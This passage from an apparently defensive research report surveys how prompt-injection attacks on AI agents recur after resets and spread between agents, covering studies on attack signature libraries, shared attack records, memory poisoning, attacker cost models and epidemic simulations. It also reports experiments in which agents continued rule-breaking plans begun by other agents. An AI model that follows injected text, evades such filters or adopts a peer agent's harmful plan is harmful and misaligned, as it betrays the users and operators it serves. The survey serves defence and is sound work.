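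Chen and Zheng analysed the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. They grouped attack texts into families of near-copies and counted a breach the first time a text from a family opened a given account. After 73% of the 12,531 breaches, the owner did nothing in the game for a week. When owners came back within the week, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. Of these changes, 91% were rewritten instructions, 7% were a switch to another model, and 2% were a new access code alone. Half of the changes came within about three hours of the breach, whereas the vendors in the five documented cases took weeks or months.

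An attack's success rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the victim's repair, such as less skilled players starting to use it. The researchers therefore compared each victim with the other defenders who faced the same family of attacks over the same period. In 218 breaches, players used the family against the victim both before and after the change. Its success rate against these victims fell from 54% to 24%, while its rate against other defenders fell from 30% to 28%. The drop was therefore 28 percentage points larger for the victims. The main estimate, the 24.5 points mentioned earlier, gives more weight to breaches with more precise data.

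The estimate depends heavily on how similar a later attack must be to count as the same one.

| Later attacks counted as the same | Fall in success beyond that for other defenders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 47.4 points | 35.9 to 60.9 |
| Very similar text | 37.8 points | 26.9 to 50.1 |
| Similar text (main definition) | 24.5 points | 13.3 to 36.2 |
| Loosely similar text | 16.5 points | 6.2 to 29.0 |

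The lower three rows also include identical texts, so the defences probably protected less well against variants alone than those rows suggest. Players had repaired their defences mainly against the attack they had read.

Even that repair was far from complete. When attackers resent the identical text, it succeeded 86% of the time before the owner changed anything and 36% of the time afterward, though the two rates come from partly different breaches. The 36% rate is still more than four times the 7.9% success rate of the average attack on another player in the game. This comparison overstates the old attacks' advantage, because the average includes beginners' guesses and because attackers probably chose to resend their most reliable texts. Even so, the original message may still work after an operator edits the system prompt.

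The study has other weaknesses. Players decided whether and when to change their defences. Five families of attacks carried 45% of the weight in the main estimate (leaving out any one of them gave a result between 22.1 and 29.5 points). The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2, all from 2023, and current models may well follow a rewritten instruction more reliably. But the players had an easier job than the operator of an agent. They only had to protect one phrase, and the game accepted any defence under which the model still recognised the access code. An email assistant must still forward legitimate attachments, so its operator can't make the instructions nearly as strict.

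On Tuesday, the firm's operator could add a description of Monday's message to the assistant's system prompt, which would help the model recognise that message and perhaps its near-copies. The operator could instead add a rule to ask the owner before sending any attachment outside the firm. The rule is the better choice against variants because it applies to every message, including ones that look nothing like Monday's, but the model still has to obey it while reading text that an attacker wrote to make it disobey. If the harness can hold outgoing attachments until the owner approves them, enforcing the rule no longer depends on the model.

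### Exact and abstract signatures

To recognise an attack later, an operator can store an exact or an abstract signature of it. An exact signature is the attack's text or a fingerprint computed from that text. An abstract signature describes the features that made the message a problem and leaves out the particular words, names and addresses.

As a harmless example, suppose a supplier emails the firm's assistant asking for the third-quarter financial report. The owner does not want internal reports to leave the firm without approval, but has never told the assistant so. An exact signature would store the supplier's email. An abstract one might read "someone outside the firm makes a routine request for an internal document, and the owner has not approved it". The two signatures would match different sets of later messages.

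| Later message | Exact signature | Abstract signature |
|---|---|---|
| The same email again | Stops it | Stops it |
| The same request in new words from a new address | Misses it | Stops it |
| A colleague asks for the report | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| The firm's accountant asks for the report | Lets it through | Holds it until the owner approves |

Ordinary software can compare a message with an exact signature. This check gives the same result every time and almost never blocks other messages, but an attacker can get past it by changing one word, unless the software ignores small differences. Applying an abstract signature usually takes a language model, whose judgement can vary between attempts. This kind of check will also sometimes hold up a message the owner wanted to go through, as with the accountant.

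### A library of abstract records

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, built a defence that collects abstract signatures as it is used. They model it on the immune system and call each stored record an antibody. A record holds a short summary, a description of the attack's structure, conditions that must be present, exceptions that rule a match out, a threshold and a response. For each incoming message, the defence works in four steps:

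1. A language model picks out every passage that could influence the agent, harmless ones included. It describes each by what the passage would make the agent do, how it goes about this, and how the action relates to the user's task.
2. The model compares these descriptions with the summaries in the library and selects the closest few records.
3. It scores each selected record against the passage.
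4. If a score reaches the record's threshold, the defence applies the stored response. This may be to remove the passage, block one action, change the agent's plan or ask the user.

The score combines the three parts of the description with the conditions and exceptions:

score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) / 3 × *G*.

Each *s* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the record fits one part of the description. *G* is 0 if any exception applies. Otherwise, it is the share of the record's conditions that the message meets. Weng and colleagues work through a case like the request for the report. The three fits are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00. Both conditions hold and no exception applies, so *G* is 1 and the score is 0.92. This is above the record's threshold of 0.75, so the defence stops the agent from sending the report and has it ask the user first. The agent still finds the document and notes who wants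 it. If the user had already approved the request, *G* would have been 0 and the agent would have sent the report.

The library changes after the agent has acted, depending on what the user reports:

- **An attack succeeded and no record matched.** The defence writes a new record.
- **An attack succeeded although a record matched.** It strengthens that record's response first, and may widen what the record recognises.
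- **The defence stopped something the user wanted.** It adds an exception, narrows the description or raises the threshold.
- **The defence stopped something and the user said nothing.** It notes the event, but does not treat its own decision as proof that the message was an attack.

Before saving a change, the defence strips out names, addresses and document titles, then checks that the revised record would handle the event correctly.

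### How well the library worked

Weng and colleagues tested the defence on three benchmarks. AgentDojo is a widely used set of tasks for agents with tools. AgentDyn has longer, open-ended tasks in which the agent needs to follow some instructions from third parties. Weng's team wrote the third, LatentBoundaryBench. Its attacks give an agent that handles documents or payments a legitimate request together with one that breaks an unstated rule of the user's, such as a request to pay someone the user has never paid.

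Each simulated agent faced 80 attacks in a row, starting with an empty library. Averaged over the three benchmarks, attackers succeeded in 35.0% of the first five attacks and 6.1% of all 80, which works out to about 4% of the last 75. By the end, the library held an average of 2.44 records.

The researchers also removed parts of the defence one at a time from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The table shows the attack success rates.

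| Version of the defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | LatentBoundaryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.6% | 58.8% | 99.4% |
| Complete defence | 3.8% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| Exact text stored instead of structure | 10.4% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Records never refined after creation | 6.1% | 18.7% | 5.6% |

When the library stored the exact text of attacks, it gave no protection on LatentBoundaryBench. The benchmark's attacks share a few underlying patterns but differ in wording, so a stored text never matched the next attack. This result applies only to variants, because the experimenters did not resend any attack after updating the library. They therefore did not measure how either kind of record handles a replay, though exact text would stop an identical message almost by definition.

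In a fourth version, the defence abandoned the whole task whenever a record matched. Attackers did no better than against the complete defence, but the agent finished only 13.8% of its legitimate tasks on AgentDojo, down from 57.5%, and 21.0% on LatentBoundaryBench, down from 99.0%. A good record therefore has to specify a limited response as well as a way to recognise the attack. With no attack present, the complete defence reduced the AgentDojo agent's task completion only from 70.0% to 63.3%.

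Results would probably be worse in practice. The library stayed small partly because the tests contained few kinds of attack. On LatentBoundaryBench, each agent's 80 attacks broke one of only two rules, so two good records could cover them all. A real inbox would contain more kinds of attack. The results also differed between models. With an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash, 18.8% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, and the rate was still 12.0% over the last 50.

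A bigger problem is that a record is created only when a user reports an attack the defence missed. In the experiments, the benchmark's scoring program made these reports. It could report at most ten missed attacks and ten mistaken blocks for each agent, but its reports were always correct and arrived before the next attack. Real users often miss a successful attack. Suppose every attack of a new kind succeeds until someone reports one, and the user notices each success with probability *q*. The attacker then succeeds 1/*q* times on average before a record exists, which is five times if the user notices one success in five, compared with once if the user notices them all.

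No attacker adapted to the library either. The researchers chose the attacks in advance and gave every defence the same ones in the same order, rather than developing new ones against the updated library, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. An attacker might also try to mislead the defence directly, since the language model that writes the descriptions has to read the attacker's text. The 6.1% is therefore best read as the rate for an attacker who returns with variants but does not know about the defence.

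Another of the experiments suggests that agents could benefit from records written by other people. Three volunteers who used AI agents heavily each wrote three general records for each simulated agent, without seeing any of the attacks. When agents started with these records, the average attack success rate after 80 attacks was 2.0% instead of 6.1%, and the agents were protected from the first attack onwards. Some agents, however, completed less of their work. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks GPT-5.4 mini finished while under attack fell from 52.6% to 43.5%. Weng and colleagues did not test whether a record learned by one agent would help another.

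### Who shares attack records now

Dziemian and colleagues, who organised the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, give each participating laboratory the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the full data. The public gets the testing software and only 95 of the attacks, all of which succeeded against an open-weight Qwen model but failed on every closed model. Other developers can ask the organisers to evaluate a model on the full benchmark.

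This division keeps most working attacks away from criminals, but also from defenders who could use them. For example, OpenAI does not receive the attacks that beat Claude, although attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too. Each laboratory may know of the same weaknesses from attacks on its own models, but only the two government institutes can check this across all the companies.

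The exchange is also slow. The organisers intend to run further competitions and publish updates every quarter, so an attack that first appears just after one round might not enter the collection for three months. The collection consists of contestants' attacks on simulated agents, so it would not include the message that fooled the small firm's assistant on Monday unless a contestant had come up with something similar.

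Public catalogues reach many more people but contain much less detail. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 list of the ten main risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The list includes poisoning an agent's memory. Chen and Zheng mention that prompt injection has its own entry in NIST's classification of attacks on AI, and that incident databases collect reports of AI failures. A developer can use such a catalogue to decide what to test, but an entry for "prompt injection" is too broad to work as a signature, so the firm could not use it to recognise Monday's message on Wednesday.

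Governments and companies have promised faster warnings. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes a commitment to "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". The signatories also promised a public collection of non-sensitive evaluation results.

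So far these are only intentions. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The theft of one small firm's tax documents would probably not count as a serious incident anyway. Even if it did, an alert would not protect other firms unless it described the message so that they could check their own mail for it.

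Companies also have reasons to withhold such descriptions. A laboratory's collection of successful attacks is a list of its products' weaknesses, which a rival could quote to customers and a criminal could exploit. A victim's record may contain private correspondence, because the attack arrived during ordinary work. Abstract signatures leave out names and documents, so they would help protect privacy, but they would do less to conceal the weaknesses.

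### What attackers can learn from the records

A defender who publishes an attack also makes it available to other attackers. Chen and Zheng found that when an attack beat a player in Tensor Trust, that player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was only 0.03% for attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but had not reached the player in question. Texts that a player had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis, but 23.2% of the successful ones.

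The game rewarded players for attacking one another, so a real company's staff would behave differently. Even in the game, reuse was concentrated among players who already attacked often. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that had beaten them than one that had failed against them. For players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points. If the same holds elsewhere, publishing attacks will mostly help existing attackers and create few new ones.

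Publishing an attack message puts at risk operators whose agents have not yet been attacked and who have not installed a defence. It does not improve the original attacker's chance of a successful replay, because that attacker already has the message. An attacker who returns to the same agent would benefit from knowing what the defender's signature detects. Karamchandani and colleagues built a filter for false entries in an agent's memory. In their main tests on a medical-records task, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. In a preliminary test against an attacker who knew the filter's patterns and reworded the entries to avoid them, it gave no significant protection.

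Chen and Zheng suggest that defenders could describe an attack's technique without reproducing its text, or release the text only after the recipient has changed the defence. Nobody has tested either idea. A delay would help only if it started at once, because 81% of the reuse within two weeks of a successful attack happened on the first day.

Leaving out an attack's text may not be enough, because readers can also learn the idea behind the attack. Some attacks in the game narrowly failed because the model began with the right words but added others. Players rarely sent those texts again, but they later used a related text about as often as after a successful attack. The rate was 2.2 percentage points higher after a near miss than after an ordinary failure, and 2.6 points higher after a success. An attacker might therefore still learn something from an abstract signature, but would have to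 write and test a working message.

### False entries in a shared store

A defender's records can also be wrong. Someone could report an ordinary invoice as an attack, causing every agent that uses the shared store to delay similar invoices. A false report that the defence blocked something harmless is more dangerous, because it could lead the defence to add an exception, and an attacker could then write messages that fit it. The checks in AgentAntibody confirm that a revised record agrees with the user's report, but they cannot determine whether the report is true. Weng and colleagues did not test the library with false reports.

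The closest evidence comes from attacks on agents' own memories. Karamchandani and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat a defence that flagged entries that differed from the rest by adding enough false records that supported each other. On the medical-records task, the attack worked in every trial with that defence in place. They expect the danger to grow when several agents share a memory, but have not yet tested this. A store of attack signatures has a different purpose, and its contributors may be easier to vet. But if it accepted signatures because many reports agreed, one person could use many accounts to get a false signature accepted.

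A full reset would not remove a false entry from such a store. The store is useful because it survives the reset, so an operator who restores the agent to a clean state will connect it to the same corrupted records. The operator needs a separate way to undo changes to the store and a history of who added each entry and when.

The managers of a shared store could check a reported attack by running it several times against a test agent before accepting it. An invented attack would fail to subvert the agent, and so would a harmless invoice wrongly reported as an attack. But this check works only when the harm is obvious to an outsider. The request for the third-quarter report was a problem because the owner wanted to approve such requests first. Another firm might send its reports to suppliers every quarter, so an outside test can't settle whether such a request is harmful. Records like this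 are better kept by the firm that made them, while the shared store can hold descriptions of attacks that would harm any operator.

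## When is the second subversion cheaper than the first?

An attacker who returns after a full reset will usually need less effort than the first time, because they already have an attack that works. To make the second subversion harder than the first, a defender has to make the old attack likely to fail and also make a new one harder to find, since either change alone achieves little.

### A simple cost model

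A short formula can combine the argument's premises. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. One unit is the effort an attacker needs to send a message that is already written.

- *C*₁ is the cost of first recruitment, including the search for an attack that works.
- *r* is the cost of one replay.
- ρ is the chance that a replay works if the defender has changed nothing that matters.
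- *q* is the chance that the defender has blocked the attack.
- *k* is the number of failed replays after which the attacker concludes that the attack is blocked.
- *C*₁′ is the cost of searching for a new attack once the old one is blocked.

Without a block, the attacker needs 1/ρ replays on average, which cost *r*/ρ. With a block, the attacker wastes *k* replays and then pays for a new search. The expected cost of the second subversion is therefore

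*C*₂ ≈ (1 − *q*) × *r*/ρ + *q* × (*k* × *r* + *C*₁′).

Suppose that Monday's attack on the small firm's email assistant took the attacker 100 units of effort. A replay takes 1 unit and works half the time if nothing has changed, and the attacker gives up on it after five failures. If all the operator did on Tuesday was reset the assistant, *q* is zero and the second subversion takes about 2 units on average. The table shows how this average changes as a block becomes more likely.

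| Cost of a new search | No chance of a block | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Second subversion is cheaper while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 12 | 54 | 95 | 95% |
| 200 | 2 | 22 | 104 | 185 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 102 | 504 | 905 | 10% |

The last column comes from setting *C*₂ equal to *C*₁, which gives a break-even point of

*q* = (*C*₁ − *r*/ρ) / (*C*₁′ + *k* × *r* − *r*/ρ).

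The formula is approximate because it treats *k* failures as proof that the attack is blocked. An unblocked attack that works half the time will still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time, and the attacker will then run an unnecessary search. Allowing for this lowers each break-even point by less than one percentage point, since a search against an unchanged agent costs only the original 100.

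The attack's reliability matters less than one might expect. If replays worked only 15% of the time, near the bottom of the range measured for jailbreaks, a careful attacker might allow 19 failures before giving up. The break-even points would then be 83%, 44% and 9%.

### Why a harder search matters as much as a block

When a message costs far less than a search, *C*₂ is roughly *q* × *C*₁′. Doubling either the chance of a block or the cost of a new search then roughly doubles *C*₂, and the second subversion costs about as much as the first when *q* is close to *C*₁/*C*₁′.

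How much *q* matters also depends on *C*₁′, and vice versa. If a defender is certain to block the old attack but a new one is as easy to find as the first was, the attacker's cost rises only to 105. Making the search for a new attack ten times harder gains the defender nothing if the old attack still works, because the attacker has no need to search. For the small firm, storing the text of Monday's message would raise *q* but hardly affect *C*₁′. Having the harness hold outgoing attachments for the owner's approval would raise both, since any new attack would have to get past the same check.

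Search costs can rise a lot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. If the attacker's search cost rose from 100 to 4,000, the second subversion would be cheaper only if *q* were below about 2.4%.

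Few operators can count on an increase of that size. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours to find, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed systems. These times are also for jailbreaks, whereas the attacker in the example needs an injection that gets an email forwarded. And an attacker who returns on Wednesday will face the same model as on Monday, not one released six months later.

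*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) models attacks on ordinary computer systems as a game. PLADD extends FlipIt, in which two players secretly seize a shared resource from each other and every move lowers the player's score. In PLADD, an attack takes a random time to succeed, and the attacker becomes faster after the first success. The defender can use a "take", which only regains control, like a full reset, or a "morph", which also makes the attacker's knowledge useless, so that the next attack takes as long as the first.

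Suppose a first attack takes 100 hours on average and a repeat takes two, with success equally likely in any hour. If the defender makes a take once a day, the attacker will regain control about two hours after each take and so, once the first attack has succeeded, will hold the system for about 22 hours in every 24. If the defender makes a morph once a day instead, the attacker will hold it for about 2.7 hours in every 24. But morphs usually cost more than takes. Jones and colleagues found that the cheapest policy for driving an attacker out of the game altogether could jump from never using morphs to using them as aggressively as possible.

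### An attacker can try the replay and then stop

The average in the cost model includes new searches, which a real attacker might choose not to make. Suppose *q* is 50% and a new search would cost 1,000 units. The second subversion then costs 504 units on average, five times as much as the first. But an attacker who sends up to five replays and then gives up spends only about 3.5 units on average, for a 48% chance of success. The high cost of a new search therefore discourages attackers from continuing after the replays fail, but not from trying the old message first.

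Ordinary cybercrime follows this pattern. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) analysed attacks that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years. In all four types of software they examined, the most common kind of attack was a repeat attack on the same flaw. The next attack on a computer was more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days.

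Their explanation is that preparing an attack on a new flaw has a high fixed cost, while reusing an old attack costs almost nothing. Attackers therefore wait to prepare a new attack until patches have made the old one unprofitable. The data are from 2013 or earlier and describe criminals who attack large numbers of computers at once. Groups that pursue a single victim can justify a much more expensive search.

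Hall argues in a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School that an attacker can use a cyberweapon on the same target again until the target is patched, contrary to the common view that a cyberweapon works only once.

### Exposure, knowledge and time

The simple model leaves out the risk that failed messages give the attacker away. A replay can carry less of this risk than the first search, even if the operator has become more watchful, because fewer messages fail. Suppose the firm's operator notices 1% of failed messages before the first subversion and 10% afterwards. The operator then has a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 100 failed messages in the first search, but only a 41% chance of noticing at least one of five failed replays.

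A second search of 100 messages would almost certainly alert the operator, so the operator's watchfulness hinders a new search much more than a replay. An attacker can avoid alerting the operator by searching on a private copy of the agent, as Zenity's researchers did with Perplexity's browser.

*C*₁′ can be lower than *C*₁ because the attacker learned the first time which tools the assistant has and what kind of request it will accept. If a new search costs less than 95 in the example, the second subversion is cheaper even if the defender has certainly blocked the old attack. Searching for a variant of the blocked attack may cost less than that.

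Attackers can also automate the search for effective attacks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between assistants through shared documents, used an AI agent for this search, with guidance from the researchers. The agent logged what it had tried and why each attempt had failed, so every session built on the last. An attacker with such a log keeps far more than one working message after the target is reset. The effort needed differed substantially between target models, so *C*₁′ can change if the operator restarts the target on another model.

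Automation also makes it easier for an attacker to keep trying after failures. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated network. Individual attempts to break into machines failed easily, but copies of the worm kept returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded.

The defender has time to learn too. Suppose a fix takes 80 days on average, which is in the middle of the range for the documented prompt injections, and is equally likely to arrive on any day. After *t* days, the chance of a block is then

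*q* = 1 − e^(−*t*/80).

The second subversion remains cheaper on average for about 242 days if a new search would cost the same as the first, 53 days if it would cost twice as much, and 8 days if it would cost ten times as much. An operator who can't speed up the provider's fix can shorten this period by adding a defence that any new attack would also have to overcome.

### Many copies that can infect one another

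The cost model has one attacker and one agent. If a subverted agent can pass the attack on to others, a reset agent may soon receive it again from a neighbour, without the attacker doing anything more. The standard epidemiological model for infections that people can catch repeatedly fits agents that are as vulnerable after a reset as before.

Let *i* be the share of agents that are currently subverted. The spread rate β is the number of others that one subverted agent would subvert per day if all the others were vulnerable. The reset rate γ is the share of subverted agents that operators reset each day. Then

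daily change in *i* = β × *i* × (1 − *i*) − γ × *i*.

The first term counts new subversions and the second counts resets. They balance when *i* = 1 − γ/β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the subverted share settles at 60%. On average, an agent then works normally for about 3.3 days, is subverted again, and stays subverted for five days until the next reset.

Resets alone would end the spread only if operators reset subverted agents faster than the attack could spread. In this example, they would have to reset each one within two days on average instead of five. They would also have to recognise subverted agents that quickly, which users and operators often fail to do.

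Immunity that survives a reset works differently, because it reduces the number of agents the attack can subvert. If more than 60% of agents are immune, the spread dies out. An agent stays subverted for five days and would subvert 2.5 others in that time if all were vulnerable. When only 40% are vulnerable, it subverts one, just enough to replace itself. The percentage is the same as before because this holds whether the other 60% are immune or already subverted.

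Lower coverage still helps, because with 30% of agents immune, the subverted share settles at 30% instead of 60%. For the same reason, *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions Reshape Network Immunization Outcomes* (2026), a study of how immunity affects epidemics on networks, argues against judging a vaccination scheme only by the coverage needed to prevent every large outbreak.

### Agent Smith and Cowpox

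*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known simulation of this kind, simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images as well as text. In each round, the agents formed random pairs. One chose an image from its memory and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The attacker planted an altered image that agents tended to choose and that made them produce harmful output.

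Only the agent asking the question could infect its partner, which halves the rate of spread in the equation:

change per round in *c* = β × *c* × (1 − *c*)/2 − γ × *c*.

Here *c* is the share of agents carrying the image, β is the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. *c* settles at 1 − 2γ/β, and the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, *c* settles at 20%, compared with 60% in the simpler model.

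In the million-agent simulation, almost every agent was infected before the 32nd round. The researchers had planted the image in 1,024 agents at the start to save computing time. Starting from one agent would have taken only a little longer, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population. In the ideal case with no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

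Each agent could store a fixed number of images, so it recovered when new ones eventually pushed out the attacker's image. A recovered agent had no immunity and could catch the infection again from its next partner. When Gu and colleagues cut the memory from ten images to two, the infection spread more slowly. In the 16th round, 44% to 56% of agents were misbehaving, compared with 78% to 90% with the larger memory. But the infection still reached 90% about seven rounds later.

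*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds immunity to the same kind of simulation by having a few agents screen for harmful output. When one of these agents finds an infected image, it creates a "cure", a harmless image that other agents are more likely to choose than the infected one. The cure then spreads from agent to agent as the attack did.

The researchers protected 4 of 128 agents in this way. By the 50th round, at most about 3% of agents were misbehaving, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. With 16 protected agents, the peak share of agents misbehaving fell to about 40%. The screening model missed 12.5% of harmful outputs on a single check, but it did not have to be very accurate because the protected agents met the infection many times.

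But most agents were infected before the cure reached them. With four protected agents, between 84% and 92% of the population had been infected at least once by the 32nd round. If one subverted agent can leak a client's documents, its recovery 20 rounds later would not undo the leak.

Cowpox also provides some evidence about an attacker who returns. After the cure had spread, a simulated attacker obtained a copy of it and used it to develop a stronger attack. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. The attacker now had to find an attack that could beat the cure in the competition for agents' attention and still cause harmful output, which was harder than the original search. In the cost model, the defence had raised *C*₁′ as well as *q*.

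But this immunity is stored in the agents' memories, so a full reset would erase it. In the simulations, agents with smaller memories lost the attacker's image sooner, but they also lost the cure and became vulnerable again, so more of them were infected at some point.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) includes this loss in its epidemic model, which has one rate for distributing protection and another for losing it when an agent's record of earlier exposure disappears. Suppose resets erase immunity at a rate ω and the cure reaches vulnerable agents at a rate η. Without an active infection, the immune share of agents settles at η/(η + ω). If operators reset each agent once a week on average, the cure would have to reach vulnerable agents within about 4.7 days on average to keep more than 60% immune.

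### Experiments on reinfection in 2026

*EVOMAL* (2026) comes closest to a reinfection experiment. It tested coding agents that save the small programs they write, called skills, in a library and reuse them later. In every round, the researchers replaced part of the library with fresh entries. In one version, they also withdrew the attacker's original skills after the first round. With agents running on the model Qwen3, the infection still rose to 68%, because the agents had copied the malicious content into their own skills.

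The spread continued only where agents copied the malicious content and could find the copies later. Replacing entries faster could even turn a fading infection into a lasting one. Removing the attacker's material is therefore not enough when other agents have copied it. Because the clean-up was partial, the result doesn't measure how a fully reset agent responds to a second attack.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. In one of its two settings, agents met briefly and had their contexts wiped between sessions, but the ideas survived in memory and configuration files. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Such a warning returns after every reset, unlike Cowpox's cure.

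Susceptibility also varied by model. An idea about AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Each group in these tests had only six agents. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) model agents that become vulnerable again after a reset. They also tested one step in how subversion spreads between agents, by giving agents the record of a task in which another agent had already begun to break the rules and telling them to continue. Agents on four model services took the harmful action in 40% to 95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with at most 5% on ordinary versions of the tasks.

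An agent that looks safe when tested alone may therefore be easy to subvert through its neighbours. If 40% of recipients adopted a harmful plan and passed it on, each subverted agent would need to reach only three others before its reset to keep the attack spreading. The experiment did not test whether recipients would pass the plan on, and it ran each scenario only once per condition.

### One central patch or many separate ones

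A central patch reaches every copy of an agent at once, but separate patches spread unevenly, so their effect depends on which agents are in contact with each other. The table extends the earlier example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. Each of the three kinds of protection blocks half of all attempts on average.

| Protection | Share of all agents subverted in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A central patch that stops half of the attempts on every copy | 20% |
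| A perfect patch on half the copies, with all copies in contact | 10% |
| A perfect patch on half the copies, with unpatched copies in contact only with one another | 30% |

Whether uneven protection is worse than even protection depends on which copies are in contact. When all of them are, the attack cannot pass through the perfectly protected copies, so it spreads more slowly overall. But firms that neglect updates may deal mostly with one another. Within such a group, the attack spreads as if nobody had a patch, and 60% of the group's agents end up subverted. An industry-wide figure for patch coverage would not show this clustering.

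Separate patching is also slow. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that patches for ordinary software can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable systems. At a steady pace, even a perfect patch would take at least 72 days to reach the 60% coverage needed to stop the spread in this example.

Some operators never turn on protection they already have. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. The attack survived restarts and succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped it completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the critical controls switched on.

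Independent assistants can reinfect one another without a direct connection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, simulated users exchanged ordinary documents and asked their own assistants to read and write them. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps. An operator who cleaned one assistant would still rely on the people who send it documents to clean theirs.

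A central patch has a different weakness, because an attacker who gets past it can use the new attack on every copy. Even if the search for that attack takes 1,000 units of effort, that is only 0.1 units per agent across 10,000 copies. The small firm might not be worth such a search on its own, but it would be exposed to an attack developed for all the provider's customers. The provider could make such searches less rewarding by giving customers different screens, though some customers would then have weaker screens than others.
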